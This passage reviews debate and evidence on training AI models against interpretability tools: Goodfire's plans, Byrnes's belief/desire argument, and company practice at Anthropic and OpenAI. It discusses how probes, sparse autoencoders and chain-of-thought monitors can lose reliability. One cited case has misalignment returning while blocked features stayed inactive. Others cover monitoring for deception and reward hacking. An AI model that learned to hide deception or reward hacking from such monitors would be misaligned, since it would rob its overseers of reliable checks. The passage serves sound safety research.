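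This may explain why Nanda worries more about a probe that developers keep retraining than about a frozen one. He suspects that repeatedly retraining the probe makes the model hard for any probe to read. If he is right, training on a constantly updated tool A would also make tool B less reliable if B is another probe.

### Goodfire's plan to split the tools

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) suggests using different tools for training and testing, based on how much compute they need. Training tools run throughout the process, so they have to use little compute, and Goodfire might use sparse autoencoders and similar methods there. A thorough test happens only once, before release, so it can use slower methods, such as activation oracles or AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model.

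Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent the two sets of tools can be. It is more hopeful about flexible tools such as activation oracles. It also calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier model.

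Goodfire hopes to use interpretability tools in training to control what a model learns from each example. If a model trains on maths solutions written in the style of a pirate, it gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate which features each text would strengthen, and wants developers to be able to teach the model the maths without the pirate style.

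Removing the pirate directions from the update fails because the model learns the style another way. This isn't surprising, since training on pirate-speak still rewards talking like a pirate. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem by not working against the training signal. One of Goodfire's inspirations is preventative steering, which supplies a trait during training so that the weights don't have to learn it.

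A critic in the discussion *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) objects that choosing among components works only if developers can identify and correctly interpret all of them. Otherwise, training pressure moves to the components they don't understand. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment, misalignment returned while the blocked features stayed inactive, which supports this objection. But Prasad and colleagues found that their probes still worked after training, though they call this only a first data point.

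Some critics also distrust Goodfire's commercial incentives. In a discussion on *TheManxLoiner's Shortform*, one of them worried about a company whose whole value comes from measuring misalignment and then training against the measurement. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, replied that he would endorse this in a frontier training run only with a strong solution for keeping training tools separate from testing tools. He also considers leading AI companies unlikely customers, because there are so few of them and they would have strong reasons to build the technology themselves. But he would not promise never to sell to them, since a technique that met his standard would do no good unless somebody used it when it mattered. The critic was somewhat reassured, but pointed out that a leading company could buy Goodfire.

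### Separating what a model believes from what it wants

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models. He thinks plain interpretability-in-the-loop training is almost certainly a very bad idea for them unless the tools become good enough to catch every problematic thought, which he calls a long shot. But he believes human brains do something similar with more success. People feel compassion when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so some part of the brain must read that belief and turn it into a reward or a punishment.

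In his account, this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. In a simplified model, he treats desires as a weighted sum that scores each thought or plan. Rewards change these weights, while beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong. An unpleasant reading therefore makes a plan less attractive, but doesn't directly push the belief into a form that the reader can't detect.

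The separation is still not a complete defence. Byrnes conceded in a February 2026 correction that rewards can reinforce an evasive plan that the system finds by chance. He also thinks people get around their own reactions. He suggests that some people who find eye contact overwhelming learn to direct their attention so that they avoid the reaction while still understanding that the other person is angry.

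Language models have no such division between beliefs and desires, so his argument doesn't yet give developers a method. A commenter on his post suggests gradient routing, which limits which weights a given training signal can change. Rewards based on interpretability would then update only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter adds that nobody knows whether such weights exist, or how to create them without making the model less capable. Prasad and colleagues also kept the reward from changing what their probes read, but they did so by running the probes on a frozen copy instead of the model being trained.

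### Do shaping penalties use up a tool?

Penalties that encourage sparsity, modularity or locality make their own measures uninformative. If training forces 999 of every 1,000 weights to zero, the number of nonzero weights no longer helps anyone judge how clear the model is. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes the general point that once developers guarantee a property by construction, testing for it becomes worthless, although the property may still make good models more common. SoLU undermined a more valuable measure, because a neuron's strongest activations stopped being a reliable guide to its meaning.

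A deception probe should fare better. If an honest model and a deceptive one are equally sparse, they incur the same sparsity penalty, so the penalty doesn't directly reward hiding deception. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes an abstract by Kaufmann and colleagues that makes a similar distinction for written reasoning. They predict that rewarding the reasoning makes it less informative if that reward conflicts with the reward for the final output, but does no harm if the two rewards are unrelated. In their experiments, conflicting rewards did make the reasoning less informative.

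The probe could still get worse by accident, as truth probes did when Fu and colleagues pruned a model. In the earlier example, a shaping penalty might leave the share of bad models at 20% and change only how well the tool works. If the tool then caught 97% of bad models, 0.8% of the models that passed would be bad. If it caught only 80%, the figure would be 5%. The penalty's effect on the safety of released models would therefore depend mostly on whether it made the held-out tools better or worse, which researchers could measure.

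Penalties based on an inspection tool are riskier. When researchers trained a model to suit sparse autoencoders, a newly trained autoencoder was a poor independent test because it missed the same things as the old one.

In some kinds of training, the model must be able to read the result. A comment on Byrnes's post describes a method in which an automated process rewrites the model's prompt, instead of changing its weights, until the model does better at a task. The model has to understand the prompt to follow it, so people can probably read the prompt to see what the model has learned, at least with current models. The developers judge the prompt only after training ends, so nothing during training rewards concealment. A sparse network doesn't have to read its own weights, so it can do its task equally well however hard they are for people to understand.

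### What companies say they do

Nanda said in February 2026 that developers generally consider it fine to train on a model's behaviour but bad to train on its chain of thought, and that hardly anyone trains on its internals. No leading company appears to have announced that it trains its main models on readings of their own activations. But companies publish few details of their training, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that none of them does.

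Anthropic's published accounts describe interpretability mainly as a way to inspect models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for that model, has a long section on how the model's representations changed during training and how the model behaved when researchers inhibited its internal representation of being evaluated.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company also monitored activations during training. It sampled transcripts, and people reviewed those that most strongly activated features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4.7. The features help people decide what to read and are not used to set the reward. But if staff repeatedly change the training in response to problems they find, until the features stop activating strongly, the features may gradually become less reliable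 for detecting problems.

Companies can also train on an inspection tool by mistake. OpenAI found that it had shown models' chains of thought to some of the graders that set rewards. It argued that this did little harm, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the AI safety group Redwood Research calls this moderately strong evidence against serious damage, since it rules out a very large effect.

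OpenAI intentionally trains the chain of thought in a method called deliberative alignment, which uses examples of written reasoning that apply the company's safety rules. In the original version, the judge that sets the rewards later in training doesn't see the reasoning. Schoen complains that OpenAI never published evidence that the method leaves the reasoning as informative as before. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* says the method is probably fine but acknowledges that the arguments for this are vague.

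The technical difficulty of training on activations may not deter companies for long. Nanda expected the necessary changes to be a "massive pain", but a commenter estimated that adding a probe's reading to the reward would take a few days at most. Nanda conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying", but still expected companies to want a significant gain before they tried it.

According to another comment in the same discussion, developers have already used something similar. A reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, is often a language model with effectively a linear probe on its last layer, and using one has not obviously damaged interpretability. But that probe reads the reward model's own activations, not those of the model being trained, so a reward model is more like the frozen copy in Prasad and colleagues' work than like a probe on the model being trained.
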